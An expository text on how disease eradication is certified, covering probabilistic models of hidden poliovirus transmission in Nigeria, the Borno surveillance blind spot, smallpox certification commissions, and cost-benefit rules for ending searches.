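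By the time *Eradication of wild poliovirus from the Americas* (1997) appeared, investigators had examined more than 9,000 cases of acute flaccid paralysis since the region's last case of wild polio and found no wild virus in any of them. Debanne and Rowland's 1998 statistical analysis of the region's data put the chance of undetected indigenous transmission below 5% after four years without a case, according to Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson's *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication* (2019). The international commission had certified the region after little more than three years without a case.

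Both papers therefore appeared after the Americas had used the three-year period and the Global Commission had adopted it. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the commission finalised its criteria in 1997, so Eichner and Dietz may have reassured it, but their simulation cannot be the source of the number. The simulation also gave the number rather narrow support, since it described one imaginary town with perfect reporting.

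In *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission*, Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues (2015) modeled real places instead of the town, using each place's birth rates, vaccination history and quality of surveillance. They ran each model 1,000 times, first assuming that every paralytic case was reported and then using their best estimate of actual surveillance. The table shows how many months without a reported case were needed for 95% confidence that the virus had gone.

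| Place and virus | Every case reported | Estimated actual surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan, wild type 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Northern India, wild type 1 | 8 | 8 |
| North-west Nigeria, wild type 1 | 12 | 15 |
| Israel, wild type 1 | 15 | 11 |
| North-west Nigeria, vaccine-derived type 2 | 25 | 28 |
| North-west Nigeria, wild type 3 | 34 | 45 |

With perfect reporting, the wait ranged from about half a year to almost three years. Imperfect reporting usually made it longer. Israel is the exception because its second figure includes sewage tests.

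How strongly a period without detected cases indicates absence depends as much on local vaccination as on surveillance. In Tajikistan, an explosive outbreak caused many cases in a short time and the response ended transmission quickly, so a few months without cases were strong evidence of absence. Certification is hardest where vaccination is nearly good enough to stop transmission, because the virus can then circulate for a long time with long gaps between paralysed children. In the model, gaps in vaccination in north-west Nigeria between 2010 and 2013 allowed type 3 to persist in this way.

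For type 1, the longest wait was 15 months, well under the rule's three years. *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* notes that other models of northern Nigeria also found that about one year could be enough. By then Nigeria was already reporting no detections, and it was an unusually hard test of the calculations.

### Nigeria from 2014 to 2020

Nigeria had two long periods without detected wild poliovirus, the 23 months before type 1 reappeared in Borno in July 2016 and the four years between that outbreak and Africa's certification. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) examines what a scenario tree would have shown the commission in each period.

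They built the tree separately for each of Nigeria's 774 local government areas and each month. One branch covered the steps from a child's paralysis to laboratory testing, much as in Australia. The other covered detection in sewage. An infected child had to live within five kilometres of a sampling site, someone had to take a sample while the child was shedding virus, the sample had to be good enough to contain intestinal viruses, and the laboratory had to find the polio among them. They updated the probabilities of most of these steps every month from the previous year's records and gave more weight to areas where polio was more likely to be spreading.

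The analysis set the design prevalence at one infected child in 100,000 and required the system to detect this even if it occurred in just one of the 774 areas. In an area with 100,000 children, that is a single infected child. The prior probability of absence was centred on 50%, and the monthly risk of reintroduction on one in a thousand. To allow for uncertainty, the analysis repeated the calculation with 1,000 random draws of the inputs.

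The resulting sensitivity was low because most infections cause no paralysis and few Nigerians lived near a sampling site. Across the country, the two kinds of surveillance together had a 5–9% chance of detecting the virus each month in the first period and a 6–12% chance in the second. Counting areas without any site, sewage sampling covered only about 3% of an area's population in an average month. Its estimated sensitivity averaged 96% where it covered more than 10% of the population, but 2.6% across all areas and months.

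By July 2016 the model's probability of freedom was 85.2%. A hand calculation gives almost the same result with a 7% chance of detection each month, which is near the middle of the estimated range. The chance of missing a virus for 23 months is then 0.93^23, or 0.188, and with a prior of 50% the probability of freedom is 1/(1 + 0.188), or 84%. Including the reintroduction risk lowers it to 83%.

The second period without detection was longer, and surveillance was somewhat better. The probability of absence passed 95% about two months earlier than the 2.9 years that Eichner and Dietz had calculated, and by August 2020 it was 98.2%. About half of the remaining doubt came from the assumed risk of reintroduction, so further waiting could not have removed it. Nigeria also opened many new sewage sites, which from mid-2018 were more sensitive than AFP reporting. By August 2020, the sewage evidence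 alone would have given a probability of 91%.

The close agreement with Eichner and Dietz is partly luck, because the two studies made such different assumptions that their answers could easily have differed. Eichner and Dietz assumed a single population of 200,000 with perfect reporting and no sewage sampling, while Nightingale and colleagues assumed weak surveillance of a whole country.

### What the Nigerian estimate depends on

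The prior makes a large difference. With a sensitivity of 7%, 23 silent months raise a prior of 10% to 37%, a prior of 50% to 84% and a prior of 90% to 98%. Nightingale and colleagues chose 50% as a neutral value but admitted that it could be optimistic just a month after the last detection. They suggested consulting a panel of experts and setting the prior case by case, since the end of a large recent epidemic differs from the end of a sporadic chain of cases. The commission would then have to defend a judgement instead of a formula, although choosing 50% is also a judgement.

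The published 95% uncertainty interval for July 2016, 77% to 90%, also depends heavily on the prior. Most random draws of the prior fell between about 37% and 63%. With sensitivity fixed at 7%, those two values give 76% and 90%, so varying the prior alone nearly reproduces the interval. If experts had disagreed more widely about the prior, the interval would have been much wider.

The design prevalence mattered even more. When the researchers relaxed it from one infected child in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the probability of freedom reached 95% after about 12 months. At one in 1,000, it took four months. Nigeria would have passed the 95% mark in 2015, while the virus was still present. Nobody knows the lowest prevalence at which polio can keep spreading, so the researchers chose a strict value, partly because a premature declaration would be so harmful. "98% free" means a 98% probability that,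 in every area, fewer than one child in 100,000 was infected, which is a slightly weaker claim than no infection.

The two sources of evidence also have to be independent. AFP surveillance alone gave a 75% probability of freedom in July 2016 (odds of 3 to 1), and sewage alone gave 65% (about 1.86 to 1). Multiplying the odds gives the combined estimate of about 5.6 to 1, or 85%. But violence that keeps health workers out of a district stops them from collecting both stool and sewage samples. If sewage sampling had found only what AFP reporting would have found, the combined probability would have stayed at 75%. The researchers found a weak positive correlation of 0.28 between the two sensitivities across areas. They expected that allowing for it would lengthen the wait slightly without changing their conclusions. That is plausible for Nigeria as a whole, but less so for the areas at war.

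The estimate of AFP reporting may also be too high. The researchers assumed a 90% chance that health workers would report a paralysed child, and scaled it by each area's AFP rate relative to the target of 2 per 100,000. Many areas reported ten times the target. The estimated sensitivity fell slightly in the second period as the average rate dropped from 18 to 6.7 and fewer cases had adequate samples. Both rates are far above the target, but a rate nine times the target cannot make a child with polio nine times as likely to be reported. Many of the extra cases may be children with milder weakness whom officers reported as a precaution. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know at what point a higher rate stops meaning better detection. If their estimate treated increases beyond that point as better detection, the true probability of freedom in 2016 was lower than 85%.

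### What two outcomes can test

Nightingale and colleagues conclude that their results were consistent with what happened in both periods, and that this supports using the method in Afghanistan and Pakistan. A commission that required a 95% probability of absence would have refused to certify Nigeria in July 2016 and agreed in August 2020. But a commission using the old three-year rule would have made the same decisions, since the first period without detection lasted 23 months and the second about four years. The two outcomes therefore don't show that the model is better than the rule it might replace.

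The two outcomes are also weak evidence that the model's probabilities are right. In July 2016 it gave about a 15% probability to the virus being present, and the virus was present. In August 2020 it gave 98% to the virus being absent. Multiplying these gives the pair of outcomes a probability of about 14.5%. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% both times would have given the pair 25%. This doesn't refute the model, since events with a 15% probability happen quite often.

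The 2020 outcome is also uncertain, because the evidence that the virus had gone is that nobody has found it since 2016. Six more years of searching have made its absence very likely. Still, the researchers were testing a calculation based on years without detection against an outcome that is itself known mostly from the lack of detections.

They also used the same two outcomes to judge their assumptions. The looser design prevalence looked wrong because it classified Nigeria as free of the virus while the virus was spreading there, and the stricter one looked reasonable because it did not. This is a sensible way to choose an assumption, but the Nigerian record is then no longer an independent check on the result.

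A proper test would need many places where detections had stopped. If a method gives each of them a 95% probability of absence, the infection should turn out to be present in about one in twenty. Polio has provided very few such cases. The five correct regional certifications that reassured the commission's expert group are also a weak test, because if each had had only an 80% chance of being correct, all five would still have been correct about one time in three.

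Researchers can test the inputs more often than the final probability. Estimates from earlier polio studies ranged from 1% to 30% for the sensitivity of AFP surveillance and from 30% to 55% for sewage sampling, partly because the studies defined sensitivity differently. Researchers can narrow the range for sewage by looking for the vaccine virus. After a campaign with live oral vaccine, thousands of children shed it at a known time and place, and a sampling site that fails to find it would probably miss wild virus as well. Kroiss and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of sewage sites this way in 2018 work reviewed by Nightingale and colleagues. The same check doesn't work for AFP reporting, because the vaccine almost never paralyses anyone.

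## Populations that surveillance does not reach

Researchers can check whether a sewage sampling site would detect polio by looking for vaccine virus in its samples, but only where vaccinators have held a campaign. The part of north-eastern Nigeria where wild polio survived until 2016 had no campaigns, no sewage sampling sites and no polio officers whom families could tell about a paralysed child, so years without a detection there were not evidence that the virus had gone.

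### Borno, 2012 to 2016

Nigeria had 1,122 cases of wild polio in 2006 and six in 2014 (Adamu, Archer and colleagues, 2019, *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*). Five of the six were in Kano state, including the last, a child who became paralysed on 24 July 2014. Nigerian laboratories found no wild virus in any sample for the next 23 months, and in September 2015 WHO took the country off its list of polio-endemic countries.

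Meanwhile Boko Haram, a jihadist group, was taking control of much of Borno, in Nigeria's north-eastern corner. *Historical reconstruction of inaccessibility status in Local Government Areas* (Forbi, Musa and colleagues, 2023) draws on polio workers' recollections of which districts they had been able to enter. They could enter every district in 2010 and 2011 but lost access to five in 2012. Access was most restricted from 2014 to 2016, almost exactly the period without detections.

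Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017) report in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas* that in those two years polio teams could not work properly in about half of the state's settlements and did not work at all in areas held by insurgents. The fighting had also destroyed nearly two-thirds of Borno's health facilities. The programme knew about the gap in these areas, but Forbi and colleagues write that many of its staff thought the people living there were too few and too scattered to keep the virus circulating. Satellite images from December 2016 suggested that about 468,800 children under five were still there.

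On 10 August 2016 the government reported two paralysed children in Borno, who had fallen ill on 4 and 13 July. Two more fell ill in August. All four were about two years old, and two had never received polio vaccine while the others had not completed the course. Health workers found all four in areas they could reach. Forbi and colleagues write that all four had escaped from areas closed to health workers, while Nnadi and colleagues write this only of the two who fell ill in August.

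### Dating the silence from the virus's genes

Copying errors change about 1% of the letters in poliovirus's genetic code each year, at a fairly steady rate. Laboratories usually compare a stretch of about 900 letters, which gives about nine changes a year. If a new virus differs from the most similar one on file by 27 letters, about three years of spread probably separate them. The estimate is too high if the older virus was a cousin of the new one rather than its ancestor, because some of the changes then happened on the older virus's own branch.

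A healthy six-year-old who had been in contact with one of the Borno patients carried a type 2 poliovirus descended from the oral vaccine. It differed from the vaccine strain by 37 nucleotides and from its closest known relative by 25. The virus accumulates nine changes a year, so it had been spreading for about four years, and surveillance had missed it for nearly three.

Nnadi and colleagues traced the wild virus's closest known relative to Borno in 2013, but WHO's *Government of Nigeria reports 2 wild polio cases, first since July 2014* and Forbi and colleagues give the year as 2011. The virus had therefore spread undetected for three to five years. The four patients' viruses were also only distantly related to one another. A single recent importation would have left four nearly identical viruses, with their closest relatives in Pakistan or Afghanistan, so several chains of infection must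 have survived in or around Borno.

Officials had been counting Nigeria's time without a detected case from July 2014, when one was found in Kano. By then the Borno chains of transmission had gone undetected for a year or more, and by 2016 for about as long as the three-year rule required, if not longer. Bad luck can hardly explain this. If only 50 children a month had caught the virus for three years, there would have been 1,800 infections and, at one paralysis per 200 infections, about nine paralysed children. The chance that none was paralysed is 0.995^1,800, or about one in 8,000. Children were almost certainly paralysed in the closed areas without being reported.

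### What the models had said

Famulare (2015), in *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, simulated how long a chain of infections could last before it died out or paralysed another child, using growth rates from Nigeria's earlier polio records. The model gave an 84% probability that wild type 1 poliovirus was gone from Nigeria by 31 March 2015, eight months after the Kano case. If the virus was still there, the chance of a new case by the end of the year was 99% according to the paper's abstract and 95% according to its detailed results.

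Famulare also tried a pessimistic scenario, in which surveillance found only half of all paralysed children and the number of infections stayed constant on average. Even then, the probability of absence from Nigeria would reach 93% by the end of 2015 if no case appeared. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues later misquoted this as a figure for Africa. For Africa, Famulare multiplied Nigeria's 84% by the corresponding probability for Somalia, where the most recent case outside Nigeria had occurred, and got 70% for March 2015. The paper concluded that it would be reasonable to regard the continent as free if no case appeared by the end of 2015, and none did.

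*A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* simulated the spread of the virus among 1,322 linked population centres. It estimated a 91% probability that Kano was free of type 1 in October 2015. The researchers correctly offered this as an upper bound for the whole continent, since Africa could not be free of the virus if Kano was not. But the probability for Africa could have been much lower, and the virus was present in Borno State at the time.

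A forecast of 84% should be wrong about one time in six, so the virus's survival alone would be only weak evidence against Famulare's model. The failure to detect it by the end of 2015 is stronger evidence. Under the model, there was a 16% chance that the virus was present and, if it was, a 1% to 5% chance that it would stay undetected until then. The combined probability was between one in 600 and one in 125.

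The model failed because Famulare had assumed that surveillance was equally likely to find paralysed children wherever they lived. The pessimistic scenario kept this assumption, because it halved the chance of detection everywhere. The biological part of the model seems to have been sound. It predicted that vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus was probably still spreading in Nigeria, and in May 2015, close to the predicted time, a child in the Federal Capital Territory fell ill with it.

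The Kano researchers had assumed that vaccination campaigns would continue and that surveillance would find paralysed children. In a postscript dated August 2016, they acknowledged that neither was true in the closed parts of Borno. They had earlier been somewhat reassured that several models with very different designs agreed. But all of these models depended on the assumption that surveillance covered every place the virus might be, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

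The programme's indicators gave no warning either. Between 2013 and 2016, most Nigerian districts consistently reported acute flaccid paralysis at ten times the target rate or more, according to Nightingale and colleagues. Borno reported 354 cases in 2015. If a little under half of its roughly six million people were under 15, that was about 13 cases per 100,000 children, more than six times the target, in a state where teams could not work in half the settlements. The towns that teams could reach evidently reported enough cases to keep the state's rate high despite the lack of reports from everywhere else.

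Sewage samples taken in March 2016 in Maiduguri, the state capital, contained a vaccine-derived type 2 virus whose closest relative was last detected in May 2014, so a poliovirus had escaped notice for nearly two years. Officials increased sampling there from monthly to weekly but found no wild virus in the sewage that summer.

### The arithmetic of a blind spot

Suppose that there is a 50% probability that the virus has gone, a 45% probability that it survives where surveillance has an 8% chance of detecting it each month, and a 5% probability that it survives where nobody looks. After *n* months without a detection,

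P(absent) = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.45 × 0.92^n + 0.05)

As months pass without a detected case, the middle term of the denominator shrinks towards zero, but the 0.05 does not change. The probability of absence therefore cannot rise above 0.50/0.55, or about 91%.

The last column of the table assumes that somebody has found a way to search the closed area, with a 2% chance of detection each month.

| Months without detection | No blind spot | 5% blind spot | 5% in an area with 2% monthly detection |
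|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| 36 | 95% | 87% | 91% |
| 60 | 99% | 90% | 97% |
| 120 | over 99.9% | 91% | 99% |

The probability that the virus survives in the blind spot rises from 5% to 9%, because each month without a detected case makes survival elsewhere less likely. This limit on confidence in eradication is more serious for a certifying commission than the one from reintroduction, because the remaining doubt is about the original chain of infection, not new arrivals.

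To reach 95%, the commission would have to start with a probability of no more than 2.6% for the blind spot, and to reach 99%, no more than 0.5%. It cannot get that starting probability from surveillance records, because they come from the places that surveillance reaches. It has to estimate it from other information, such as how many people live in the closed area, how many have been vaccinated, and how often residents meet outsiders.

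### How small a group can hide the virus

Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues modelled a poorly vaccinated group inside a well-vaccinated population whose surveillance found 95% of polio cases. If members of the group had a fifth of their contacts with outsiders, surveillance within the group made little difference, because the virus kept spreading to outsiders and paralysing children whom surveillance did reach. But in a completely isolated group of 100,000 people, with a 10% chance of detecting each paralysed child, it took almost six years without a detection to reach 95% confidence that the virus was gone.

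The virus was detected sooner in larger groups, because more children there became paralysed. With 500,000 people and the same 10% chance, the wait was slightly over two years. In very small groups the virus soon ran out of people to infect, and it never lasted longer than 16 months in a closed group of 1,000. The wait was longest in groups of 20,000 to 30,000 people, where it could reach nine years. These groups were unvaccinated and cut off from everyone else, and the model left out seasonal changes. With 20,000 people, the virus lasted five years in about 36% of simulations, but in only 8–22% when the model included a yearly peak in transmission.

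The trapped population of Borno was much larger than this worst case, with more than 400,000 children under five alone. If it had been one connected group with even a 10% chance of detection, somebody in the model would probably have noticed the virus within a few years, so the actual chance must have been close to zero. The comparison is rough, because fighting had split the population into many separate communities and families were fleeing.

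In 2017, after Borno, Vallejo and colleagues suggested that polio could circulate unnoticed for years even with perfect surveillance of cases, but they later issued a correction because an error in their model had made the virus unrealistically contagious. In the original model, an unvaccinated population of 10,000 had a 22% chance of going at least three years between successive cases. That result would have undermined the three-year rule everywhere, not just in war zones.

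Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson (2018), in *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations*, rebuilt the model used by Vallejo and colleagues and ran it up to a million times for each scenario, instead of 1,000. At a more realistic level of contagiousness, 13–14% of the original runs with at least two cases had included a gap of more than three years between cases, compared with 5–6% of the new runs. The new figure falls to 3–4% if runs in which the virus died out before causing a second case are also counted. They also objected that the original calculation gave the chance of a long gap in a chain of infection that was known to continue, while a commission needs the chance that a chain is continuing after a long gap.

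The researchers' objection is right, and so is their complaint that a group with no vaccination and no outside contact would not have perfect surveillance. They were defending conclusions from their own earlier models, but the historical record supports them. They note that every documented case of prolonged silent circulation occurred where surveillance probably had gaps. Type 3 poliovirus reappeared in Sudan and Chad in 2004 after no reported cases from 1997 to 2003. An outbreak detected in South Sudan in 2008 came from three years of undetected spread during a conflict, according to *Conducting public health surveillance in areas of armed conflict*.

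### Smallpox in a refugee camp

Smallpox could also escape surveillance, even though every chain of infection was visible, because the people who saw it could call it by another name or keep outsiders away.

East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, had its last case of smallpox in August 1970, and surveillance teams found no more that year or the next. Civil war broke out in March 1971, and about 10 million refugees fled to India. Between 200,000 and 300,000 of them lived in the Salt Lake Camp near Calcutta. India's health ministry had ordered the vaccination of all refugees, but the agency running medical care at Salt Lake ignored the order. Smallpox probably arrived in November, and the camp's health staff recorded the cases as chickenpox. West Bengal's state officials did not let national or WHO staff visit the camp, according to *Bangladesh*, a chapter of the official history of smallpox eradication.

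On 19 January 1972 an American epidemiologist saw a television film of the camp and thought some of the people in it had smallpox. He telephoned the US Communicable Disease Center (now CDC), which telephoned WHO. WHO then sent a telex to the Indian government. West Bengal's director of health services categorically denied there were any cases, but a member of the national staff flew to Calcutta anyway and immediately found many.

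Vaccination began on 23 January, but by then about 50,000 refugees had already left the camp for home in Bangladesh, which had become independent in December. The official history estimates that vaccinating the refugees in the Indian camps in 1971 would have prevented 223,000 later cases in Bangladesh and more than 40,000 deaths.

The smallpox programme's staff argued that large numbers of cases could not go unobserved in a crowded place. Many people at Salt Lake saw the cases, but the programme did not learn of the outbreak for about two months. The programme's check on chickenpox reports might have exposed the mistake, but only if someone from outside was allowed to examine the patients. The film exposed it instead, because it happened to show the patients to outsiders.

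### Outbreaks that China did not report

Variolators caused smallpox outbreaks in northern China in the 1960s, but WHO did not know this when it declared the disease eradicated. It believed China's last endemic case had been in 1961. The variolators' region had been free of smallpox since the 1950s, but they kept the virus in sealed jars of honey and inoculated their own children every year to keep it alive. When vaccine ran short in the early 1960s, parents turned to them. The outbreaks caused 286 cases in Inner Mongolia between 1962 and 1964 and 32 in neighbouring Shanxi in 1963 and 1965, according to *The Completion of Global Certification*.

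WHO learned of the outbreaks in northern China only in 1984. Five years earlier, Frank Fenner, the Global Commission's chairman, and Joel Breman of WHO had toured Beijing, Shanghai and Yunnan, the southern province with the last endemic cases, and were confident that China's surveillance would have detected any outbreak after 1960. In a sense they were right. Zhao Kai, a scientist at a national vaccine institute in Beijing, had investigated the northern outbreaks at the time and recovered live virus from patients and from the variolators' material. He was also one of the three scientists who prepared China's report for WHO in 1979, but the information did not reach the commission.

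The certificate was still correct. China had no cases after 1965, and the commission met 14 years later, so a four-year error in the date of the last case did not matter. A commission that dated the last case to 1961 and waited two years could have certified the country in 1963, the year of the largest outbreak.

### Searching closed areas

The most direct remedy is to enter the areas that surveillance does not reach. After the 2016 cases, vaccinators went into parts of Borno with soldiers or armed local volunteers, while satellite tracking recorded where they had been. In areas the vaccinators could not enter, the programme recruited informants with mobile phones, who reported paralysed children and guided their families to places where health workers could safely take samples. Analysts counted inhabited settlements on satellite images, which gave the commission an estimate of how many people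 surveillance was missing.

By December 2017 they estimated that 157,000 children under five remained in fully closed areas, a third of the number a year earlier. Much of the fall came from people fleeing or the army advancing. If the smaller number cut the 5% in the earlier example to 1%, the maximum probability that the virus was absent would rise from 91% to 98%. This could happen without better surveillance, although the people who had left would also have to be free of the virus.

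When surveillance teams cannot enter an area, they can examine people who have left it. Smallpox investigators did this for Tibet, which WHO staff could not visit, by surveying 2,350 Tibetan refugees in Nepal. They found 43 with pockmarks, but none of the 43 was under 14 in 1975 or remembered having smallpox after 1961. This suggested that smallpox had ended in Tibet in the early 1960s. That date was roughly right, since China later confirmed a few cases there in 1962 and 1964, which it traced to importations from Nepal.

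Stool samples from healthy children leaving a closed area can reveal poliovirus without the long wait for a paralysed child. WHO's *Wild polio and vaccine derived polio in Nigeria* reports that one of the first three infected children found in Borno was a healthy contact of a patient. If one child in 1,000 inside the area is shedding the virus, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of finding it, and if one in 10,000 is, it takes about 30,000. These figures hold only if the children who leave resemble those who stay, which is doubtful if the most isolated villages are the hardest to escape from. Health workers also need to record where each family came from. Reviewers of the Borno outbreak asked for better ways to do this, because a case found in a camp may come from a distant district.

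Certifiers can also focus the search on places where the virus would most likely have survived. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues advise closing surveillance gaps in any isolated population that has had wild polio in the past decade. They warn that national indicators can miss gaps affecting only tens of thousands of people.

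## Who certifies, and when it is reasonable to stop searching

Every surveillance system has gaps, and somebody has to decide whether they are small enough to ignore. The staff who ran the campaign know the gaps best, but they also have the most to gain from a favourable verdict. WHO's smallpox staff accepted that other scientists could reasonably question their judgement, however objective it was. Many health officials doubted throughout the campaign that eradication was possible, and they were unlikely to stop vaccinating just because the campaign declared success. From 1973, WHO therefore asked groups of outside experts, called *international commissions*, to judge whether each country or group of countries was free of smallpox.

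### South America and Indonesia

The first commission was a poor model. Its five members spent two weeks assessing South America in August 1973, a little over two years after the continent's last known case, which was in Brazil. Brazil's government insisted that its own secretary of public health, Alfredo Bica, chair the commission. Several members had worked on the eradication programme. The smallpox unit gave them no detailed plan, and they examined the records superficially, according to *The Certification of Eradication*.

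The commission accepted that smallpox had gone from South America but recommended that the whole continent keep vaccinating. The official history treats this as a failure to grasp what eradication meant. That seems harsh, because later commissions also advised countries to keep vaccinating until WHO had certified the whole world, according to *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the same history. The commission's superficial examination was the more serious fault. Its verdict was right, since smallpox has not returned to South America, but it added little to what the programme's staff already believed.

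The smallpox unit asked the governments of Australia and Malaysia to nominate members for the next commission, which went to Indonesia in April 1974. Both countries were at risk of importing smallpox if it survived in Indonesia, so their experts had a reason to be critical. At the first briefing in Jakarta, one of the two mentioned recent rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other thought smallpox was almost certainly present in the city's slums. The unit welcomed their doubts, because other countries would find the verdict more convincing if the evidence changed these two members' minds.

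The commission also had better evidence. Its chairman, the American paediatrician Paul Wehrle, had visited beforehand to find weaknesses in surveillance and help the government plan how to fix them. Health staff then searched high-risk areas, and the chiefs of tens of thousands of villages declared in writing that they had looked for smallpox and found none. A chief could sign without searching, and Indonesian officials had concealed cases before, so these declarations were weak evidence alone. But the commission's members could check them. Julie Sulianti Saroso, who ran disease control in the health ministry, invited them to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries".

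Sulianti Saroso was herself a member of the commission, which was a weakness. Later commissions, with few exceptions, excluded nationals of the country under review. India's commission included an Indian military doctor so that members could visit areas closed to foreigners.

Starting with Indonesia, WHO allowed commissions only two verdicts. Members could declare themselves satisfied that smallpox had gone, or state that they would be satisfied if the country took certain measures. A sceptic therefore had to specify what would change his mind, such as another search of a particular district, and governments did not face open-ended demands for more evidence. This also favoured eventual approval, because a commission had no formal way to conclude that smallpox was probably still there.

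The commissions were less independent than this procedure suggests. The smallpox unit decided when a country was ready, helped choose the members and sent staff to help prepare the evidence. It also drafted the final report of the Global Commission, whose secretary was Arita, the unit's head. Twelve members reviewed the draft in Nairobi, and the commission then debated the revised version at a four-day meeting. WHO could hardly have avoided all of this, because few other people knew enough to assemble the material. The number of outsiders who saw the evidence was a better safeguard. The international commissions included 76 experts from 48 countries, and WHO's publicity encouraged anyone with doubts to speak out well before the final verdict.

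### What the commissions examined

A commission could not examine even a small proportion of a country's people, and experts of the right standing could spare only three or four weeks. The members therefore judged whether the surveillance system would have detected smallpox if the disease had spread during the previous two years.

They usually spent two or three days in the capital studying the country's report. Then they split into teams of one or two and travelled for one to three weeks, mostly to places with the poorest records or an unusually high risk. Each day they chose for themselves which villages and clinics to visit. They interviewed health workers, compared local records with the national report and usually carried out small surveys of their own, like the one that cast doubt on Burma's pockmark figures.

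Visiting the weakest places is an efficient test, because if the worst clinics would have noticed smallpox, the others probably would have too. The test works only if members can tell which places are weakest, and they might not visit a district with tidy but false records. Time was also short. Seven experts judged the fifteen countries of western Africa in just over three weeks.

By 1977 WHO also had to decide what to ask of countries that had been free of smallpox for decades. The smallpox staff did not want to set these requirements alone, since critics could have accused them of choosing convenient evidence. That October, 17 outside experts met in Geneva and sorted the countries into three categories. Early in 1978 WHO formed the Global Commission from most of the same people, and the commission added a fourth category.

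| Category | What WHO required | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A visit by an international commission | Countries with endemic smallpox in 1967 or later |
| 2 | A visit by selected experts | China, Iran, Thailand |
| 3 | A detailed written report | Kuwait, Viet Nam, Madagascar |
| 4 | A signed statement that the country had had no smallpox for two years | Iceland |

WHO took special measures in 79 countries. International commissions certified 63 of them, and the Global Commission judged the other 16 from expert visits or written reports. Another 121 countries and territories sent signed statements.

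The categories matched the effort to the risk. Iceland's statement was weak evidence, but smallpox was very unlikely to be spreading there unnoticed, so the commission needed little more. A statement from Iran would not have been enough. Its government had reported no cases after 1963, even though smallpox returned in the early 1970s, and WHO learned of its return from a consultant and other international staff.

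Certifying the whole world also required more than certifying each country. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley, 2023) gives the example of a pest-control programme that declares ten zones free when each has a 95% probability of being free. The probability that all ten are free is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the commissions had been 95% sure about each of their 63 countries, and their errors had been independent, the probability that all 63 were free would have been about 4%.

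Ramsey and colleagues' remedy is to keep watching the zones already declared free, where any survivors should multiply and become easier to find. Any remaining smallpox would likewise have become easier to find as time passed. When the Global Commission made its final decision in December 1979, South America had gone six more years without a known case after its own commission's visit.

### How polio and rinderpest differed

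Polio certification has three levels. A national committee reviews its own country's evidence, a commission for each WHO region judges that region's countries together, and the Global Commission judges the world. WHO had learned to keep nationals off the smallpox commissions, but polio certification begins with them, partly because visiting foreigners could not easily follow surveillance that runs for decades and national experts should know which districts the clinics fail to reach. But national experts may be reluctant to embarrass their own health ministry. The regional commission can correct for this by comparing the evidence from neighbouring countries, which would be the first to suffer if one of them were wrong.

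For rinderpest, OIE judged each country's application, and a joint FAO/OIE committee then considered whether the national results justified a worldwide declaration. FAO had coordinated the campaign, so it was less separate from the judges than WHO had tried to be for smallpox. But recognition was harder to keep, because countries had to confirm it every year, whereas a smallpox commission judged each country once.

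### When another search is worth its cost

Certifiers can declare eradication too early or too late. After a premature declaration, people stop vaccinating, and the infection can spread through a population that becomes more vulnerable each year. A late declaration wastes money on unnecessary searches and vaccination, and it prolongs the harm vaccines do. Smallpox vaccine occasionally killed people, and live polio vaccine can paralyse a child or, where few children are immune, start an outbreak. The polio programme plans to withdraw that vaccine from routine use only after certification, so delay means more paralysed children.

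Ecologists who remove invasive plants and animals have worked out how to weigh these mistakes against each other. In *Optimal eradication* (2006), Regan, McCarthy and colleagues called certainty that a weed has gone "fanciful", because surveys miss plants and seeds survive in the soil. They advised stopping the search when its expected cost exceeds its expected benefit, rather than declaring success at an arbitrary level of confidence.

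The simplest version of this reasoning looks one search ahead. Another search helps only if the infection is present and the search finds it, and the benefit is then the damage that a wrong declaration would have caused. If *p* is the probability that the infection is present, *s* the chance that a search would find it, *D* the damage avoided and *c* the cost of the search, it is worth searching again as long as

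p × s × D > c

The cost *c* includes any harm from continuing precautions during the search, such as polio cases caused by the vaccine.

Suppose a government has just seen what may be its last case of a cattle disease and thinks there is a 50% chance that the infection survives. A year of searching costs $2 million and has a 50% chance of finding the infection if it is there. Wrongly declaring eradication would cost $100 million. The expected benefit of the first year's search is 0.5 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $25 million, which is well above its cost.

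Each year without a detection lowers *p*. After four such years *p* is 5.9%, and the expected benefit of a fifth search is $2.9 million, which is more than the cost. After five years *p* is 3%, and the expected benefit of another search is $1.5 million, which is less than the cost, so the government should stop. It would then be 97% sure that the disease had gone. The table shows how the stopping point changes with the damage.

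| Damage from a wrong declaration | Years without a detection before stopping | Probability of absence by then |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | 67% |
| $100 million | 5 | 97% |
| $1 billion | 8 | 99.6% |
| $10 billion | 12 | 99.98% |

A fixed 95% threshold would make the government in the first row search for too long and the one in the last row stop far too early. But a rough damage estimate is enough. Making it ten times larger adds only three or four years of searching, because each year without a detection roughly halves the remaining probability that the infection is present.

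Suppose a $2 million search had only a 5% chance of finding the infection and a wrong declaration would cost $100 million. Under the formula, the government would stop searching after eight years, even though there would still be a 40% probability that the infection was present. That justifies ending that search, but not declaring the country free of infection and stopping vaccination. The government should look for a better method and keep its precautions in the meantime.

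A government that looks only one year ahead may also stop searching too soon if a surviving infection is growing. Next year's search might not justify its cost, but a search two years after that might, because there would be more cases to find.

Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues did this kind of calculation for foxes on Phillip Island, off southern Australia, in *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator*. Foxes were the main reason that only one of the island's ten penguin colonies was left. The researchers estimated that about 11 foxes remained in mid-2012 and calculated when managers should declare success if nobody found another.

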